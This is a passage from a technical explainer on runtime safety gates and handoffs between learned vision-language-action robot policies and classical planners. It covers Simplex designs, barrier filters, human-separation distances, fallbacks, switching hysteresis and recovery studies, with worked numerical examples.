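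*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes the requirement for such a proof. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment.) Its design, black-box Simplex, makes no assumptions about the quality of either controller and does more checking at run time. For a VLA policy, it would work like this:

1. The policy proposes its next chunk.
2. The fallback planner computes a sequence of commands that starts where the chunk would end. The sequence has to finish in a state where the robot can safely remain, such as standing still away from people.
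3. A checker simulates the chunk followed by the planner's sequence.
4. If no step breaks a limit, the robot executes the chunk and stores the sequence. Otherwise, the robot discards both and executes the sequence it stored last time.

The stored sequence passed the check for exactly the state the robot is now in. So the robot always has a safe way out, provided it starts with one and the simulation is accurate. A poor planner can't make the robot unsafe, but it causes more rejections, because the checker must reject even a harmless chunk if the planner finds no safe way out afterwards.

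An arbiter that checks the actual chunk can be less strict. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s with 0.60 m of clearance. The rule for half-second checks requires 0.75 m, so the robot would have to brake. But if the chunk slows the robot smoothly to 0.4 m/s, the robot travels 0.35 m during the chunk and needs another 0.04 m to stop, for a total of 0.39 m. Black-box Simplex therefore lets the policy continue.

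*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* tests the design on two problems. In one, several robots must move without colliding, and model-predictive control, which re-optimises a short plan at every step, provides the safety. In the other, neural networks keep groups of F-16 aircraft apart. The controllers sometimes proposed unsafe actions, but the run-time checks still prevented collisions. Both tests were simulated, so they are weak evidence about robots with faulty sensors or an unexpectedly heavy load.

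The planners that Agrawal and colleagues describe take milliseconds at most, so a robot arm could probably compute one plan per chunk. Contact is harder to handle, because a geometric checker would reject every grasp unless someone specifies which contacts are allowed.

### Changing the command instead of the controller

A control barrier filter, the usual form of the filtering described at the start, leaves the policy in command and limits how quickly the robot may approach danger. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then picks the command closest to the policy's that satisfies

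$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\gamma\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, $h = 0$ and may not fall at all.

For a robot whose speed can change almost instantly, $h$ can be the clearance beyond a fixed minimum. With $h = 0.1$ m and $\gamma = 2$ per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s, the limit in the earlier shelf example.

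A heavier robot can't change speed at once, so $h$ has to include the braking distance: $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. Putting this into the inequality limits the robot's acceleration towards the obstacle to

$$\dot v \;\le\; a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

For a robot at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s², with $\gamma = 2$ per second, the filter compares with a Simplex switch as follows:

| Clearance | $h$ | Barrier filter | Simplex, checking every 0.05 s |
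|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.75 m | may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² | no change |
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m | may hold its speed | no change |
| 0.50 m | 0.25 m | must brake at 1 m/s² or more | no change |
| 0.25 m | 0 | must brake at 2 m/s² | already braking fully, since about 0.30 m |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, which suits an arm carrying a full cup. Hobbs and colleagues list smooth and minimal changes among the reasons runtime assurance is growing more popular. Simplex leaves the policy alone for longer, then takes over completely. At the boundary, both methods give the same command. The inequality assumes continuous control, so a filter that updates only once per chunk needs extra clearance, as the switch does.

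A filter can leave a learned policy stuck. Suppose a person's forearm lies between the gripper and the block. The policy keeps pushing towards the block, the filter keeps cancelling the push, and the robot stays in front of the forearm indefinitely. The policy's images now show a scene that probably never occurred in the demonstrations. A planner could back the gripper away and approach from the other side. It seems sensible to use a filter for brief corrections and switch to a planner if the corrections continue past a time limit, which someone has to choose.

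### When a person comes near

Near people, the required clearance also has to cover the person's own movement. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, describes speed and separation monitoring. The robot must stop before the distance to the nearest person falls below

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C + Z.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the reaction time, from when the person appears in the sensor's view until the brakes act. $T_s$ is the stopping time and $B$ is the distance the robot travels while stopping. $C$ is a margin for an arm that reaches past the sensor's detection zone, and $Z$ is a margin for errors in the measured positions.

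Take a person who walks at 1.6 m/s and a robot that moves at 1 m/s and stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 m. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the distance before margins is

$$1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 \text{ m}.$$

With a reaction time of one second, it is

$$1.6 \times 1.3 + 1 \times 1 + 0.15 = 3.23 \text{ m}.$$

Slowing the robot helps, but it can't make up for a slow reaction. The next table assumes that the robot always brakes equally hard:

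| Robot speed | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.5 s | Reaction 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m/s | 0.89 m | 1.93 m | 3.23 m |
| 0.50 m/s | 0.49 m | 1.33 m | 2.38 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.31 m | 1.05 m | 1.98 m |

A robot that takes one second to react must stay at least 1.6 m from a person, even if it barely moves, because the person can cover that distance before it reacts. The two could not work at the same table. A vision-language model that takes a second to answer is too slow to be the only protection against a moving person, so a laser scanner or another fast distance sensor has to trigger the stop.

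An arbiter can turn the 0.1-second column into safety regimes, which are physical conditions where stricter rules of command apply. The robot may move at full speed when nobody is within 0.89 m, at half speed down to 0.49 m and at quarter speed down to 0.31 m, and it stops if anyone is closer than that. In practice, the margins would increase all these distances.

A planner can follow the same path at any speed, but a VLA policy learned to move at the speed of its demonstrations. PickNik's robot software, MoveIt Pro, won't start a learned policy if the robot's speed setting is below 100%. If the software can't slow the policy down, the planner has to control the robot in the half-speed and quarter-speed regimes, so the policy has to yield at 0.89 m.

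Speed and separation monitoring treats everything that might be a person as a person, which makes a robot stop for a cardboard box. A vision-language model could tell the two apart and let the arm pass closer to the box. But a hand may replace the box a moment after the model's verdict. One remedy is to let the extra margin depend on both the verdict and its age. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that the object is a person, let $p_1$ be its value just after a verdict, and let it drift back towards a cautious value $p_0$ as the verdict ages by $\tau$ seconds:

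$$p(\tau) = p_0 + (p_1 - p_0)\,e^{-\tau/T}, \qquad m = m_{\text{object}} + p(\tau)\,(m_{\text{person}} - m_{\text{object}}).$$

Suppose the margin is 2 cm for an object and 10 cm for a person, on top of the reaction and braking distances. With $p_0 = 0.6$, $T = 1$ second and a new classification of "object" that sets $p_1 = 0.1$, the margin starts at 2.8 cm. It grows to 5.3 cm after one second without another classification, and approaches 6.8 cm if none arrives.

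This is better than trusting an old verdict, but it doesn't guarantee safety. If the model mistakes a hand for a box, the margin is smallest just after the mistake. If the model correctly identifies a person, the formula still shrinks the margin from nearly 10 cm to 6.8 cm over time, even if the person is still there. An engineer could fix the second fault by keeping the full margin until a new verdict arrives. The first fault would remain, because the vision-language model is part of the safety system as long as its verdicts can reduce the margin.

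### The gates in a commercial product

Commercial software already puts checks between a VLA policy and the motors. PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior* documents how MoveIt Pro runs policies such as π0.5 and SmolVLA. It lists four protections:

- **Joint limits.** The software checks the position, speed and acceleration of each joint at every point of a chunk, and rejects a chunk that exceeds a limit.
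- **Collisions.** It checks the robot against itself and against a 3D model of the scene, with some padding. It rejects a chunk that would collide and stops the robot if a new object in the model gets in the way.
- **Force.** A controller stops the run when a force or torque reading crosses its limit, which catches unexpected contact.
- **Continuity.** The software smooths each chunk and blends it into the next. If a chunk arrives late, the robot pauses.

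Continuity has less to do with safety than the other three, and the pause can be dangerous because the robot starts moving again without warning when the next chunk arrives. PickNik therefore tells users never to treat a pause as a safe moment to approach. The new chunk may also be based on images that are several seconds old.

PickNik acknowledges that the collision check covers only obstacles in the scene model and that no check can determine whether the policy's plan makes sense. It also acknowledges that a common type of gripper gets none of the four protections. The software keeps the gripper's targets within its mechanical range, but the policy can still open the gripper at any time, even when it is holding something. The robot could therefore drop a full cup on someone's hand even if the arm's motion passed every check.

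Any contact the task needs must also be permitted in advance, because the software reads the list of permitted contacts once, before the policy starts. If the list doesn't allow the gripper to touch the red block, the software rejects every chunk from the moment of contact, and the grasp fails.

These gates protect against many bad commands, but they don't provide speed and separation monitoring, because checking a path against the current scene doesn't establish that the robot could stop for a person who keeps walking towards it. When a gate rejects a chunk or stops a run, no planner continues the task unless an integrator has added that handoff.

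### Can safety rest on the gate alone?

Runtime assurance should let engineers replace the policy without repeating the safety case, provided the gate is sound. Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying the gate doesn't become harder as the policy grows more complex. They still regard runtime assurance as extra protection, and want developers to have some confidence in the policy itself.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions that the promise requires. The draft is theoretical and has no experiments, but its conditions are easy to apply to a robot with a VLA policy.

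The most basic condition is that every command passes through the gate, even when the policy is very confident. Wan and colleagues show that skipping the check at high confidence, whether to save time or avoid needless stops, creates a bypass, because a policy that always reports high confidence would never be checked. High confidence therefore can't cancel a reason to yield, although low confidence can add one. The gripper in PickNik's software has a different kind of bypass, because its commands reach the hardware without a collision or force check.

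Retries can also undermine a gate. Suppose a statistical test lets through an unsafe action 5% of the time. If the policy proposes ten unsafe actions in turn and the robot executes the first one that passes, the probability that one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

With fifty proposals, it is 92%. These figures assume independent errors. If the test makes the same error on every proposal, retries don't increase the risk. In the worst case, the error probabilities add up. Retries are easy with a flow-based VLA policy, which outputs a new action chunk each time it starts from fresh noise.

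Wan and colleagues solve this by computing the whole set of allowed actions before looking at any proposal. The risk is then the probability that this set contains an unsafe action. Further proposals don't raise that probability, because the policy can only choose from the same set. A barrier filter works this way, since its inequality defines all the allowed commands at once.

Over a whole run of $T$ steps, the probability of breaking a safety limit is then at most

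$$\Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

$\Gamma$ is the probability that the robot's true state ever lies outside the region its sensors indicate. $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the gate computes the wrong set at step $t$, and $\eta$ covers the remaining uncertainty in the design, such as the fallback. If $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.01%, it adds up to 15% over a 30-second run at 50 steps a second. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic computation, for which $\varepsilon_t = 0$, so the statistical risk comes only from estimating the state.

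That estimate has to hold for all measurements together. If a robot has 13 independent measurements and each falls within its interval 95% of the time, all 13 do so at once only 51% of the time.

The bound also has to hold for any policy. Conformal thresholds like those in the previous section usually come from runs of one policy, so they don't qualify. When engineers install a new version of the policy, they can keep a valid gate for physical danger but have to recalibrate the failure score.

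### What the sensors can't distinguish

A gate can't respond to a difference that it can't observe. Suppose a box hides part of the table, and a fast reach behind it is safe if nobody's hand is there. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the gate forbids the reach when the space is empty, and $\alpha$ the probability that it allows the reach when a hand is there. Let $\delta$ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Wan and colleagues prove that

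$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

If $\delta = 0.2$ and the gate allows the reach in 90% of the empty cases, then $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha \geq 0.7$, so the gate also allows the reach in at least 70% of the cases with a hand behind the box. A better gate or a better-calibrated policy cannot lower this bound with the same sensors.

The robot can still be safe if a fence keeps hands out of the hidden space, or if the robot reaches slowly enough that the motion is safe whether or not a hand is there. If no such motion exists, the robot has to use the fallback. Adding a second camera behind the box would raise $\delta$ and is often the better option, because the robot could then work at full speed when the space is empty.

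If both controllers depend on one depth camera and it misses a wine glass, either controller may hit the glass, and the collision gate would approve either motion. Handing control to a classical controller doesn't help in this case, however well engineers have verified it.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) put a Simplex layer around learned controllers and warn that errors in perception carry over into the explicit world model that the safety checks use. They want perception software to report an object as unknown when the evidence is poor, so that later stages don't treat a guess as a fact.

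Separate sensors help much more than separate algorithms. Suppose a camera misses a glass in 5% of scenes. If the policy and the gate both use that camera, they both miss the glass in those scenes. If the gate also has a second sensor with an independent 5% miss rate, both sensors miss the glass in only 0.25% of scenes. Real sensors are rarely independent, and a transparent glass is difficult for laser scanners as well as cameras. A force sensor in the wrist fails for different reasons, but it can detect the glass only after the robot has touched it.

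### When the fallback isn't safe

The recoverable set depends on what the fallback can do, and that can change during a task. If a heavy load reduces the robot's deceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s², braking from 1 m/s takes 0.33 m instead of 0.25 m. The earlier rule still leaves the policy in control until braking begins 0.25 to 0.30 m from the obstacle, so the robot would hit it at up to 0.5 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues note more generally that a guarantee becomes invalid if the real machine differs significantly from its model.

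Stopping is also the wrong response in some states. An arm that has pinned someone's hand against the table keeps pressing if it freezes. It needs to release the pressure, which may mean backing off in a direction the planner has checked. An arm that stops while holding a pan over a flame meets the standards of speed and separation monitoring, but the pan keeps heating.

An industrial arm can usually cut its motor power and apply its brakes, but a humanoid robot that loses power falls over and may land on someone. Its fallback has to keep it balanced or lower it to the ground, which requires working motors, working sensors and enough space.

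The arbiter should choose the fallback based on the robot's state. If the arm is in free space, the robot can brake. After contact with a person, it should release and retreat if there is room. If the cameras fail, it shouldn't use a fallback that needs a new map. There may be no single fallback that works in all these cases, so engineers have to keep the robot out of states in which every fallback is bad. For example, if the fallback is braking, they have to limit the robot's speed before it picks up a heavy load.

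### What the rules require

Current rules cover the safety of the complete machine, and none of those below prescribes a particular handoff between a VLA policy and a planner. However, they make a simple, separate safety function easier to justify than a learned one.

ISO published the current edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers its installation and use in a particular workplace. Part 2 now includes the requirements for robots that share space with people, previously in ISO/TS 15066. The standard is for industrial settings, so it doesn't cover household robots. ISO standards aren't laws, but manufacturers often use them to show that they comply with the law.

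Safety functions, such as stopping when a person comes too near, must be far more reliable than robot trials can establish. A function rated at performance level d under ISO 13849 must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and testing one robot for that long would take 114 years. A policy that succeeds in 99% of its 30-second runs fails more than once an hour. Most of those failures are harmless, but the success rate doesn't show that dangerous ones are rare enough. Engineers can show this more easily for a scanner, a speed limit and a brake, because they can analyse how each part fails.

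ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots that have to balance actively, including humanoids, for which cutting the power isn't a safe stop. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers artificial intelligence in safety functions. NVIDIA, describing its robot safety platform Halos for Robotics, calls TS 22440 an emerging standard and lists itself as a contributor to ISO 25785-1. Both documents were evidently still being developed at that time, so they provided weaker support for a safety case than ISO 10218.

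In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, the date given in its corrected text. The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving" through machine learning. It also requires machines with such behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space.

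This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety function. If a VLA policy moves the arm and a conventional scanner stops it near people, the learned component doesn't perform the safety function. A vision-language model does perform it if the protective distance is reduced based on whether the model classifies an object as a person. The wording leaves some room for dispute over a network that no longer changes after training.

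NVIDIA presents Halos as a foundation for such safety functions. Its computer module, IGX Thor, runs large AI models and contains a separate safety processor with its own power supply, clock and connections. This resembles two of Sha's conditions for Simplex, that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component and that the simple component always runs on time. NVIDIA also offers a design that uses cameras around the workplace, which could detect people the robot's own cameras can't see. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building NVIDIA's hardware and software into its system for detecting people.

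NVIDIA describes the safety processor as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest integrity level in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508. That rating applies to the hardware and doesn't certify a robot that contains it. The two software configurations were available only through early access, and NVIDIA said the robotics middleware wasn't yet ready for safety applications. A robot maker still has to choose the distances, verify the fallback and show that the sensors detect people reliably enough.

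## What happens during a handoff, and when does the learned policy get control back?

During a handoff, the robot drops the policy's remaining commands, works out where the arm is and what it holds, finds a goal for the planner, and joins the planner's motion to the one already under way. Choosing the goal takes the most care, because a planner that gets its goal from the suspect policy repeats the policy's mistake. The learned policy should get control back once the reason for the handoff has clearly passed and the robot is in a state from which the policy can continue. In tests published in September 2026, policies that were nearly perfect from their usual starting positions mostly failed when they started where another task had left the arm.

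### From the alarm to the new motion

Suppose the failure score crosses its threshold while the gripper is moving towards the red block at 0.3 m/s. The robot has executed 10 of the 25 steps it was going to take from the current action chunk. The arbiter first cancels the remaining 15 steps. It also has to reject any chunk that the network is still computing, because that chunk is based on images taken before the alarm and could arrive after the planner has taken over.

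Next, the robot needs an estimate of its own state. The joint sensors supply the angles at once, but the arm keeps moving for a moment after the commands change. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, a system that supervises a VLA policy and repairs its failures, predict this motion with

$$\ddot p = \omega^2\,(p^{\text{goal}} - p) - 2\,\omega\,\dot p,$$

where $p$ is the gripper's position and $\omega$ is about 12.25 per second for their simulated arm. If the arbiter sets the goal to the gripper's position at the moment of the alarm, a gripper with speed $v$ overshoots that point by $v/(e\,\omega)$, with $e \approx 2.72$. At 0.3 m/s, the overshoot is 9 millimetres. A planner that ignored the speed would start its path at a point the gripper had already passed.

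When the robot is holding an object, both the arm and the object have to clear the obstacles. CarryOn infers whether the gripper is holding something from the width between the fingers and the latest gripper command, and if so, it includes the object in its collision checks. If the robot is touching anything else, a geometric planner treats the starting position as a collision and may fail to produce a plan. Either a simpler controller has to back the arm off a little first, or the planner has to allow that one contact.

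Once it has a goal and a map, a planner needs only milliseconds. Finding the block again or querying a vision-language model can take much longer, and the simplest thing for the robot to do in the meantime is brake. If the gripper is moving at 0.3 m/s and decelerates at 2 m/s², it stops in 0.15 seconds, after travelling 2.25 centimetres. The computer can predict the stopping point, so the planner can start planning from there before the gripper stops. If the plan isn't ready by then, the tracking controller holds the arm still. A robot with black-box Simplex can instead start the escape sequence it has already stored and checked. When the handoff comes at a phase boundary and nothing has gone wrong, the robot can keep moving and plan from the point it will have reached when the plan is ready.

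Joining the new motion to the old one is easy from a standstill. If the arm is still moving, the robot can't simply swap one target for another. With the PD gain of 100 newton-metres per radian used earlier, a target that jumps by 0.3 radians produces an immediate 30 newton-metres. A smoother option is a curve that begins at the current speed $v$ and comes to rest a distance $\Delta$ away after $T$ seconds:

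$$x(t) = v\,t + \left(\frac{3\Delta}{T^2} - \frac{2v}{T}\right)t^2 + \left(\frac{v}{T^2} - \frac{2\Delta}{T^3}\right)t^3.$$

Suppose the planner has to move the gripper 10 centimetres further back within one second, so $\Delta = -0.10$ m. The gripper still moves forward 2.8 centimetres over 0.2 seconds before it reverses. The collision check therefore has to cover this joining curve as well as the planned path.

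CarryOn's routine for a dropped object contains most of these steps. It suspends the policy, moves the arm to a pose with a clear view, opens the gripper and locates the object again. It tries one or more grasps, lifts, and checks the finger width to see whether the gripper is holding the object. Then it carries the object to a point near the destination and checks the grip again. The policy resumes with its original instruction only after this second check. If the routine fails, it tries to return the arm to an earlier pose, opens the gripper there and lets the policy run for the remaining time anyway.

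### Where does the goal come from?

If the policy that reaches to 30 centimetres when the block is at 36 also supplies the planner's goal, the planner will move the gripper quickly and without collisions to the wrong place. SkipVLA's depth camera would correct this 6-centimetre error, but if the policy's backbone confuses two blocks, the planner may well move the gripper to the wrong one.

A robot can move to a stored safe pose without using its learned policy. Engineers choose the pose in advance, such as the arm folded above the table, and record its joint angles, so camera errors can't change them. The robot still has to find a collision-free path to the pose, and reaching it doesn't advance the task.

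The motion during a handoff can also come from the arm's own recent path. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) pause the policy when it seems likely to fail and play the arm's motion backwards. They record the arm's actual motion, which can differ from what the policy commanded. If the policy commands 5 centimetres down and the table stops the gripper after 1, reversing the command would raise it 5 centimetres, 4 more than it had descended. In their main benchmark, they also replay the gripper's commands backwards, so retracing past a grasp reopens the fingers.

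Retracing needs no map or object detector, and the path was free when the arm first followed it. But the arm returns only to roughly the same place, and objects that the robot knocked over stay where they fell. The policy may also repeat its mistake. Landeg and Tambe suggest that a retry can differ because the arm returns inexactly, the scene has changed, or the policy samples other actions, but they didn't separate these causes.

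A policy's earlier predictions may be better than its current ones. *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that predict images of how the task should look later. Its method stores such images beforehand and, after a failure, gives the policy one of them as a fixed goal instead of predicting a new one from the unfamiliar scene. On simulated tasks with injected failures, the success rate rose from 56% to 74%. The experiment supplied the right moment to start recovery, so it didn't test failure detection. Stored predictions also wouldn't help the policy that misjudged the block's position from the start.

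A separate detector helps because its errors needn't match the policy's. It could reveal the 6-centimetre error if the arbiter compares the detected position with the point the policy is reaching for. But detectors also make mistakes. In simulation, CarryOn at first recovered a bottle of barbecue sauce in only 3 of 20 runs. A vision-language model that reviewed failed attempts found that the detector had picked out a ketchup bottle instead. The planned grasp was also too low, and the gripper jammed on the way down. After two rounds of corrections, the total reached 17 of 20, although the later rounds reran the failed cases instead of testing new ones.

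A person can specify a goal that the robot can't determine from its sensors, such as which of two red blocks an instruction refers to, but the robot must be able to wait safely for the answer.

### What each fallback needs

The fallbacks below run roughly from the fewest requirements to the most:

| Fallback | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop (brake and lock the joints) | Brakes and room to slow down | The task, and any pressure on a trapped object |
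| Hold (keep the pose with the motors on) | Power, joint sensors and the tracking controller | The same, though the robot can resume at once |
| Retreat (move a short way off) | A direction that is free | The cause of the failure |
| Retrace (reverse the recent motion) | A record of that motion, and a path that is still free | Objects that have moved |
| Replan (take a new path to a goal) | A current map, a goal and a planner | Contact, such as the grasp itself |
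| Ask for help | A person who answers, and a safe way to wait | Nothing, if the person can fix it |

A fallback can be as simple as CarryOn's retreat. If the first action of a chunk would bring the gripper too close to an obstacle, the arm moves up and away from the nearest obstacle point for three control steps (0.15 seconds), and then the system checks the scene again.

An arbiter can move down the table when a simple response fails to solve the problem, and up when a requirement is missing. But stopping isn't always a safe last resort. If the arm is carrying a cup of hot coffee, braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface of the coffee by about 12 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the coffee rises 8 millimetres at the front edge, even without sloshing, so it spills if the cup is filled to within 8 millimetres of the rim. Braking at 0.5 m/s² reduces the rise to 2 millimetres but lengthens the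 stopping distance from 2 centimetres to 9. A gentle stop is fine when the only problem is doubt about the task. If a hand is 5 centimetres away, the gentle stop can hit it and the hard stop can spill hot coffee on it, so the robot should have been moving more slowly. With a suction gripper, a stop that cuts power to the vacuum pump drops the load.

Robots that balance need a controller that can actively move them to a safe posture. In *ELEVATE* (Liu, Corcodel and Zhao, 2026), a four-legged robot leans its front feet on a wall so that the arm on its back can reach higher. If its motors lost power in that posture, it would probably fall. The system has a separate controller trained just to bring the robot down from the wall. Each new controller starts training from states that the preceding one produced, and the system switches only when the next controller's entry conditions hold. All these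 controllers are learned, but the same precautions would suit a handoff to a classical one.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine *Automation World*, that stopping partway through an action can create its own risks. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's authorization at random moments and comparing its behaviour with the approved exit plan. For an arm carrying coffee, the test would include moments when the cup is full and moving.

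### How to prevent repeated switching

A failure score fluctuates from one check to the next. If it hovers near a single threshold, command passes back and forth, and each handoff cancels a chunk and disturbs the motion. The table shows seven checks, first with one threshold at 0.7, then with a rule that returns control only when the score falls below 0.4:

| Check | Score | One threshold | Two thresholds |
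|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | Policy | Policy |
| 2 | 0.72 | Planner | Planner |
| 3 | 0.68 | Policy | Planner |
| 4 | 0.71 | Planner | Planner |
| 5 | 0.66 | Policy | Planner |
| 6 | 0.38 | Policy | Policy |
| 7 | 0.35 | Policy | Policy |

The single threshold causes four switches, while the pair causes two. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds hysteresis. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) describes a physical version of the problem in a layer that stiffens an arm when something blocks its motion. If the arm relaxed as soon as it started moving, the remaining resistance would stop it again, and it would keep sticking and slipping.

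*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, for a class of smoothly changing systems, such a gap enforces a minimum time between switches. For example, a score that can change by at most 0.2 per second needs at least 1.5 seconds to cross a gap of 0.3. A learned failure score has no such limit on how fast it can change. In the table, it falls from 0.66 to 0.38 in one check, and it could jump back up in the next.

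A minimum stay covers that case by keeping the same controller in command for a set number of steps. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a condition for how long the stay must be. Suppose that under any one controller, and without disturbances, a deviation from the target state shrinks to at most $\kappa\rho^t$ times its starting size after $t$ steps. The factor $\kappa$ allows for some growth at first, and $\rho$, which is below 1, is the shrinkage per step. The minimum stay $\tau$ must then satisfy

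$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

With $\kappa = 4$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the limit is 6.2 steps, so the stay must last at least seven. By then the deviation is at most $4 \times 0.8^7 = 0.84$ times its starting size, and repeated switches can't make it grow. Nobody knows $\kappa$ and $\rho$ for a VLA policy, or whether such values exist, so engineers have to find a suitable stay by trial and error.

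A minimum stay alone isn't enough either. With one threshold at 0.7 and a stay of three checks, the robot above would also switch only twice, but the policy would return at a score of 0.66, when little had improved. The stay must also never delay a handoff triggered by danger, even if the policy has just regained control.

Landeg and Tambe combine these measures. With SmolVLA, the arm starts to retrace its path when the estimated probability of failure exceeds 0.97. It retraces for at least 50 steps, then stops when the probability falls below 0.2 or after 150 steps in total. The trigger is then off for 50 steps, and a run may contain at most three retreats, which keeps the robot from repeating the same mistake endlessly. Two thresholds don't guarantee a benefit. With a similar rule and a trigger at 0.90, π0.5 did worse than with no handoffs. The long retreats may have used up too much of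 the available time.

Any rule of this kind needs a score that stays meaningful while the planner controls the robot, so the policy has to keep running in the background without controlling the motors. The overlap between chunks is a poor score during that time because the planner isn't carrying out the policy's previous chunk.

Control can also return in stages. In *FastHarness* (2026), a supervisor reviews every chunk after a fault until the robot has resolved it, then returns to its normal review schedule, and later lets the policy run automatically. In one run, a bottle slipped from the gripper and recovery began at step 459. The normal schedule resumed at step 509, after the robot had grasped the bottle again, and automatic execution followed at step 534.

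### Reverse switching in the Neural Simplex Architecture

In the original Simplex design, the complex controller stays disabled after a takeover until a person re-enables it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds an automatic return, called reverse switching, and retrains the neural network while it is not in control.

The baseline controller takes over when the network's next action would carry the system out of the recoverable set. Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the network. One is that a simulation of the network in control for the next $T$ steps shows no new takeover. The other is that the system is a set distance away from the states that trigger a takeover. Both are stricter than the absence of a reason to take over, so they leave a gap between the conditions for taking control and for returning it, as two separate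 thresholds would.

Their simulated rover uses the distance rule. Let $l$ be the smallest distance to an obstacle that its sensors report, $v$ its speed and $a$ its maximum braking. The baseline takes over if the next step would lead to

$$l < d_{\text{safe}} + \frac{v^2}{2a} + \epsilon,$$

and the network gets control back when

$$l \ge m\,v_{\max}\,\Delta t + d_{\text{safe}} + \frac{v_{\max}^2}{2a} + \epsilon.$$

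The safe distance $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.2 m, and $\epsilon$, a margin for obstacles between two sensors, is 0.01 m. With a top speed of 0.8 m/s and braking at 1.6 m/s², the takeover distance at full speed is 0.41 m. The learned policy regains control at 0.81 m, which adds the 0.40 m the robot would travel in $m = 5$ steps of 0.1 seconds at full speed.

This rule works only if the baseline does more than brake, because otherwise a rover that stopped 0.45 m from a rock would stay there forever. The baseline therefore stops the rover, picks a safe direction at random, turns the rover that way and drives it until it has enough room.

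The baseline took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. In those runs it had control for an average of 156 steps, slightly more than the average length of a run by the network alone. A random heading and a strict condition for returning control are probably part of the reason it kept control that long.

The network kept training while the baseline drove. It proposed actions, and the computer simulated each one for one step and heavily penalized those that would have triggered a takeover. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the baseline from 1,000 starting points. After the retraining, it reached the target 970 times, up from 865, and triggered the takeover condition 8 times, down from 100.

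They tested the simulation rule on a model of an artificial pancreas, with $T = 10$ and a deliberately undertrained network. The baseline can only switch off the insulin pump. It can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so it has to act before an overdose. The baseline took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and never in the remaining 9,600.

These results support retraining more than reverse switching, because no experiment compared different return rules in detail. Phan and colleagues note only that the exact values of $T$ and the distance made little difference. The method is hard to transfer to a VLA policy. The rover's network had only two layers of 64 units and complete information about its state. Simulating a VLA policy even a few steps ahead requires predicting its camera images, and retraining billions of parameters during a task isn't practical on most robots. The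 distance rule transfers more easily because it needs only sensor readings.

### Can the policy continue from here?

The policy may be unable to do its job even when the robot is at a safe distance. In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied robots that receive a new instruction during or after another task. They call a state a "task island" if the policy usually fails the new task from there but does it reliably from the normal start.

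Three policies were nearly perfect on simulated tasks from the normal start. Wang, Feng and colleagues then switched them from one task to another at three different moments, using 71 pairs of tasks that involve different objects. Success fell to 26% for π0.5, 10% for GR00T N1.5 and 3% for OpenVLA-OFT. On a real arm, π0.5 completed the new task in 15 of 35 runs when the instruction changed during the approach, 5 of 35 when it changed as the gripper was about to grasp, and 6 of 35 when it changed after the first task was complete.

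The cause seems to be partly geometric. A policy tolerated a starting position up to 3 centimetres from the demonstrated ones and an approach angle about 20 degrees off. Turning the wrist about its own axis by 29 degrees in one direction did no measurable harm, but 9 degrees in the other lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. The policy could not make a new grasp if the gripper was already closed. Changing the instruction also had less effect as the gripper neared an object, altering the policy's movements 10 to 100 times less than at the start of the approach.

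Causeway brings the arm back to a pose from the new task's demonstrations. If the gripper is holding an object the new task doesn't involve, it opens first. The method then adjusts numbers inside the network so that the policy itself produces the return motion. Average success in simulation rose to 62% for π0.5, 48% for GR00T N1.5 and 65% for OpenVLA-OFT. On the real arm, 35, 33 and 29 of 35 runs succeeded at the three moments.

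A classical controller can make the same trip. For OpenVLA-OFT, the tests included two versions of a servo, a controller that drives the arm to a given pose, and a reference in which the simulator simply placed the arm there:

| Way back to the new task | Early change | Later change | After the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Causeway | 77% | 61% | 56% |
| Servo, straight to the pose | 68% | 49% | 25% |
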